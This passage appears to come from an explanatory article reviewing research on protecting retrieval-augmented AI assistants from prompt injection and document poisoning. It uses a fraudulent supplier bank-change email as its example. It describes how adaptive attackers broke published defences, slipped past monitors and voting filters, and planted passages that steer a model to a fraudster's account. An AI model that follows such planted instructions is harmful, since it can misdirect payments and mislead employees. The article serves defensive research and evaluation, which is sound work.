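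The paper gives less attention to a test in which the researchers removed the output filter from the configuration that combined every defence. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored too low to have included even one of the three secrets. Together, the remaining defences did much better than any of them had done alone. The headline figure is no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends.

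The test used only direct injection, with every attack sent as the user's own chat message. The attacker read every reply, which the sender of a poisoned email normally can't do. The results are most relevant to attacks by a dishonest employee or a customer using a public chatbot. They don't show how well any of the nine configurations would resist instructions in a retrieved document, and the test didn't cover false claims.

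Someone also has to specify what an output filter should look for. The furniture maker could easily list its passwords, but Northgate's contract prices are spread across documents that employees are allowed to ask about. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes wording copied from protected documents. The filter stopped all copying of long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each based on the previous replies, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts.

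A filter could do better against the false bank notice by comparing every account number in an answer with the supplier register and holding back any number that isn't there. Rewriting the email wouldn't help the fraudster, because 7745 still wouldn't be in the register.

### Stronger attackers and better scores

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against hostile users and planted instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every model in their main tests, including Gemini 4 Argon, still followed some planted instructions when a strong automated attacker could keep trying. However, the researchers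 had switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models.

This seems to conflict with recent results from Gray Swan's public contest, where people write the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues describe that test as close to saturated, citing attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those rates come from testing newer models on a fixed set of attacks that contestants had already written. They show real progress against known attacks, but they don't show what the same contestants could do with a few weeks to work on the new models.

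Kurakin and colleagues also gave their attacker the unusual goal of making the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model might refuse more often if the planted instruction were to make a payment, so their results don't measure how often a fraudster would succeed.

### How often researchers test this way

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, covering privacy, copyright and access control as well as poisoning and injection. In 51 of the papers the attacker could make only one query, and in 25 the attacker could make no interactive queries. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adjust them based on the replies.

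The field looks better by a broader standard. The survey's reviewers had little concern about adaptive testing in 48 of the papers, including about half of the 47 on poisoning, injection and tracing answers to their sources. This count differs from the narrower one because an attacker can tailor a document to a known defence without querying the system.

Of the 118 papers, 108 report that their method improved protection. In nearly all of them, the people who designed the defence also ran the attacks on it. They have less reason than a fraudster to search hard for failures, and even those who try hard may run out of time or computing budget. A report that a defence survived adaptive attacks is therefore more convincing if it states who the attackers were and how many attempts they had.

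### Does monitoring fail, or does it make attacks expensive?

Pessimists about monitoring can point out that a fraudster needs only one success. PIGuard lost nearly all its protection under adaptive attack, and a sixth of the LLMail-Inject teams beat four defences at once. They can argue that a detector mostly stops careless attackers, and that a company that relies on one to protect payments is worse off than one that knows it is unprotected.

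Supporters reply that those teams needed many attempts, and that at a real company each attempt would have left an email in the mailbox. The defences in the contest's first phase flagged about half of the emails that reached them. If a fraudster needed 89 attempts and each had an even chance of being flagged, the company would get about 45 alerts before the first success. A busy finance team might notice 45 alerts about emails from one sender or one supplier's bank details.

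Which side is right depends largely on where the attacker practises. An attacker who has to practise by emailing the furniture maker will probably leave a long trail of emails, while one who practises on a private copy of the same product may send only one, which no detector flags. A company can make practising elsewhere less useful by adding checks that outsiders can't copy, such as its supplier register and its nightly test questions. It should also avoid automatic replies that reveal to strangers which emails it has blocked.

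The detectors in these experiments checked content, internal signals or single tool calls. None tracked how often the assistant gives each answer, so nobody has shown whether an adaptive attacker could stay below the alert threshold of a detector that did.

For payments, the pessimists have the stronger case, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the alert. The final check on a payment should be a rule that doesn't depend on recognising an attack, like those in CaMeL. Monitoring is more useful for spotting failed attempts, which can give early warning.

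## Does a consistent or filtered answer mean a correct one?

A rule on payments can stop a transfer to the fraudster, but it doesn't correct the answer an employee reads. Many defences that protect answers rely on agreement. They remove passages that disagree with the rest, or they take answers from several passages or models and keep the most common one. This works if genuine passages outnumber planted ones and agreement is a sign of truth.

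### The case for trusting the majority

An outsider usually controls few of a company's sources. A stranger can email the furniture maker but can't edit its contract with Northgate Timber or the invoices in its archive. Quan and colleagues state that RAGSentinel, their filter for passages that differ from the majority, depends on the attacker controlling fewer than half of the retrieved passages.

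Retrieving more passages makes the condition easier to meet. With one planted passage, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 5% to 1% when the system retrieved 16 passages instead of eight. The rate fell similarly on HotpotQA but showed no steady trend on MS-MARCO.

The condition has a weakness because it counts passages, and one fraudster can write several. Quan and colleagues also warn that when the filter makes a mistake, the user may get a confident wrong answer with no visible sign of failure.

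### TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a defence with three layers, expecting each to catch what the others missed:

1. The Ingest Guard gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it at 0.5 or above. A document that contains the exact target question gets 0.5 for that alone. Repetitive wording and stock phrases such as "verified records" also count against it.
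2. The Retrieval Scorer gives each remaining passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
3. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) read the surviving passages and vote. If they disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes a second vote.

The trust score in the second layer is:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

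Provenance depends on the source, consistency measures how much vocabulary a passage shares with the others, and relevance is the search score.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system on all 2.68 million Natural Questions passages and on HotpotQA, using 100 questions from each set. For each question, they planted five PoisonedRAG documents and retrieved five passages. They then changed the attack slightly by removing the question from the start of each document and giving the document an ordinary title, but kept the false claims the same.

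| Question set | Attack | Success, no defence | Success, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Static | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Static | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

Before the changes, every planted document scored 0.5, all of it for repeating the question. Afterwards none scored above 0.31, and the Ingest Guard blocked none of the 500. The other two layers then gave no measurable protection, even though the second used labels that no company would have. The researchers had marked the planted documents as poisoned, which gave them a provenance of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an unknown source.

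It is less certain that the defence made things worse on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues blame the second search, which they say discarded genuine passages. But when they varied the number of planted passages, it discarded no genuine ones when three or more of the five were planted. The undefended system also used one model instead of three, so weaker models on the panel might explain some of the difference. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

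### Agreement among the three models

To test the second and third layers by themselves, Mohanty and colleagues fixed how many of the five passages were planted. Agreement is the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer, so 1 means all three models always agreed.

| Planted passages | Attack success | Agreement | Questions that lost a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
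| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

A single planted passage succeeded 13% of the time, although genuine passages outnumbered it four to one. Even with nothing planted, the system discarded genuine passages for 11 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently and the software counted the different wordings as disagreement.

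Mohanty and colleagues expected the consistency score to favour genuine passages until planted ones made up half the total. On Natural Questions, it began to favour planted passages at about 21%. Texts written to support the same false claim share a lot of vocabulary, so two planted passages averaged a consistency of 0.63 while the three genuine ones averaged 0.50. The switch came at 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. A company would have to measure the switch point on its own documents, since the researchers' formula for predicting it failed.

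The paper describes agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, but its table shows that the models' agreement was high both when all the passages were genuine and when all were planted. It was lowest when the passages were mixed.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each of three models independently answers 7745 with probability *p* and 2210 otherwise. Either all three agree, giving an agreement of 1, or two of them do, giving 2/3. The average is:

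agreement = 2/3 + 1/3 × (p³ + (1 − p)³)

| Chance that a model answers 7745 | Average agreement | Chance that the majority answers 7745 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 97% |

Agreement of 0.91 could therefore mean that the majority is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. As planted text raises *p* from 50% to 90%, agreement and the error rate rise together. Using models from three companies doesn't solve this, because they all read the same passages. RobustRAG's isolation addresses the problem more directly by limiting each passage to one vote.

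### Shared mistakes and repeated claims

Models also make the same mistakes as each other when no attacker is involved. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting couldn't identify which one.

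Choosing models from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated samples from the same model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and voting among three of them brought almost no benefit.

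Voting can still help when models' errors are less closely linked. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement across independently trained models can outperform a specialised checking model on reasoning problems. Those models work on a problem separately, whereas the models on an assistant's panel start from the same retrieved evidence, which an attacker may have written.

The way software counts votes also affects which answer wins. An attacker's answer tends to be short and specific, while honest answers vary in wording. If software counts only exact matches, "7745" can win with four votes out of ten because the other six answers are all phrased differently. *SMSR* (2026) calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of 15 scenarios, counting verdicts instead of exact wording cut the attacker's success rate from 93.3% to 13.3%.

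A model reading several passages together can also give too much weight to repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally chose claims from government sources over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the choice. Additional training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79%. Most models also chose one of the claims more often than they responded that the question couldn't be answered, although they had too little information to decide.

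Three reports of a bank change are better evidence than one only if they have separate origins. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models take this into account. Changing whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol followed the source that had been more accurate in the past. With a trusted record that settled the question, the differences between models mostly disappeared, and 11 of the 13 models chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

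A company could reduce the effect of repetition by counting sources instead of passages, so that five emails from one sender count as one source. That would stop a fraudster with one account from outweighing the contract by sending more emails, but it would help less against someone who controls several accounts.

### Counting the errors a defence adds

Most tests of defences count the attacks they prevent, but a defence can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong therefore compare four answers to each question, using clean or poisoned retrieval with the defence off or on. In each condition they measure *r*, the share of answers that contain the attacker's target. With *c* for clean, *p* for poisoned, 0 for defence off and 1 for defence on, their main measures are:

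N = r(p,0) − r(p,1)

H = r(c,1) − r(c,0)

N is the net reduction in target answers under attack, so a higher value is better. H is the increase when nobody is attacking, so a positive value is a cost. These are the results for their adaptation of TrustRAG, the defence that clusters passages and then uses the model's own knowledge, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage:

| Retrieval | Target appears, defence off | Target appears, defence on |
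|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

This gives N = 0 and H = 12 percentage points. TrustRAG removed the target from 20 poisoned answers but added it to 20 others. By this measure, it gave no net protection against the attack and made ordinary answers worse.

Dahal and Xiong then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. Of the 100 poisoned answers, 35 endorsed it without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG. TrustRAG was the most effective of the three defences they compared by this measure.

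The two methods disagree because the first only searches for the target's text. An answer such as "One email gives 7745, but the contract and invoices give 2210" contains the attacker's number but also warns the employee about it. TrustRAG's answers were long enough to mention a claim and reject it, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 additions. The other 14 additions were answers that questioned or rejected the planted evidence.

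Some of the test questions probably add to the problem and might explain part of the increase on clean passages. The PoisonedRAG set for HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions with "no" as the target, and a plain text search would find "no" inside "know". It also includes questions such as which of two people was born first, where a full explanation would name both.

The judge isn't fully reliable either. In a check against human labels, weighted towards difficult cases, it gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 answers and matched the human label on 64 of them, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. This uncertainty doesn't reverse the result for TrustRAG. The judge gave no definite verdict on ten of the defended answers, and even if all ten endorsed the target, the total would be 21, still well below 35.

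Fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean more correct answers. An assistant that always replied "the sources conflict" would endorse nothing, but it wouldn't answer users' questions. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure correctness on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, but the judge couldn't determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, so the harm to ordinary users is unknown.

They also tested a prompt that told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The number of answers endorsing the target rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. They don't explain why. Perhaps the warning made the model discount the genuine passages as well, leaving the planted claim as the clearest answer. Companies should test a warning like this before using it, even though adding one takes almost no effort.

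### When planted passages are everywhere, or incomplete

Uniform evidence can also defeat detectors that look for outliers. Dahal and Xiong tested one that checks for unusual gaps between the passages' retrieval scores, and set its threshold to flag about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, it intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target when there was one planted passage, but none of the 96 when there were five.

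With five planted passages, everything the model received came from the attacker, so there were no genuine passages to contrast with the planted ones. Even with the threshold lowered to allow a false-positive rate of about 20%, the detector caught no more than four of the 96. A test with only one planted passage would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

An attacker can also plant a passage that is harmless by itself. Suppose a dishonest haulage firm already supplies the furniture maker, and a genuine register entry lists the firm's account as ending in 5531. The firm plants a note saying that Northgate now bills through it. The note contains no account number and the register entry doesn't mention Northgate, but together they lead the assistant to give 5531 as the account for paying Northgate. A check for contradictions between these two passages would find none.

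Dahal and Xiong tested this idea on 311 HotpotQA questions. A text search found the target in 27 answers, but only seven of these needed both the planted and the genuine passage. With a different retriever there were two such cases, and with a larger model there were none. The attack is possible but was rare in these tests. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven, but the total number of answers containing the target rose from 27 to 37.

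### The same email, true or false

The wording of a bank notice can't show whether it is genuine, and an email from Northgate's real mailbox may still come from an intruder. If the assistant retrieves the same contract, old invoices and email in both cases, any method that uses only this text will be wrong in one of them or leave the question open:

| Method | If the email is false | If the change is genuine |
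|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 2210, correct | 2210, a closed account |
| Follow the newest document | 7745, the fraudster's account | 7745, correct |
| Report the conflict | No answer until someone checks | No answer until someone checks |

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) discusses a similar difficulty with two passages about Mount Everest, one placing it between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. A search step can't easily separate them because both are about the mountain's location. The paper recommends handling such cases when the model generates its answer. That could work for Everest, since models have learned where it is, but not for Northgate's bank details.

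### Checking the claim against a record

The furniture maker needs evidence from a source that the email's author doesn't control. It could check its supplier register, or call Northgate using the number in the signed contract rather than the one in the email, which might belong to the fraudster.

The register still lists 2210 whether or not the change is genuine, so at first it can show only that nobody has confirmed 7745. On the call, Northgate either confirms or denies the change. If the change is genuine, finance updates the register, and the assistant can then use the new number without another call.

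The check itself can be ordinary software:

1. It finds any account number in the assistant's draft answer and identifies the supplier.
2. It looks up that supplier in the register.
3. If the numbers match, it releases the answer.
4. If they differ, it holds back the number, tells the employee that the details are unconfirmed and asks finance to call the supplier.

This works no matter how many emails the fraudster sends or how well they are written. It also takes little work for bank details, because they rarely change. A company with 300 suppliers that each change banks once every ten years would make about 30 calls a year for genuine changes, plus any prompted by fraud or typing errors.

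Mohanty and colleagues describe a related system, RAGShield, designed to catch insiders who alter a figure in a legitimate document, such as changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the document's vector, so a filter based on similarity would miss it. RAGShield extracts the figure and compares it with a registry drawn from several sources. It also checks whether the change came when official updates normally happen. This timing check would suit annual price lists better than bank details, since a supplier can change banks in any month.

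The register then becomes the obvious target. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were particularly likely to follow false claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool. If a fraudster gets 7745 into the register, the assistant may repeat it more confidently than if it had come from an email, and it will pass the software check. The company should therefore limit who can edit the register, require a second person to approve changes and keep the old values. The assistant shouldn't be able to update the register from an email.

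When automatic monitoring detects a changed answer, the alarm should therefore start this check, not be used to decide which answer is true. A monitor that automatically restored the old answer would block the fraudster, but after a genuine change it would send employees to a closed account.

Records cover only some of what employees ask about. Account numbers, contract prices and order quantities usually have an official source, but no register shows whether Northgate is likely to deliver late next winter. For a question like that, the assistant can show who made each claim and when, but employees have to judge the claims themselves.
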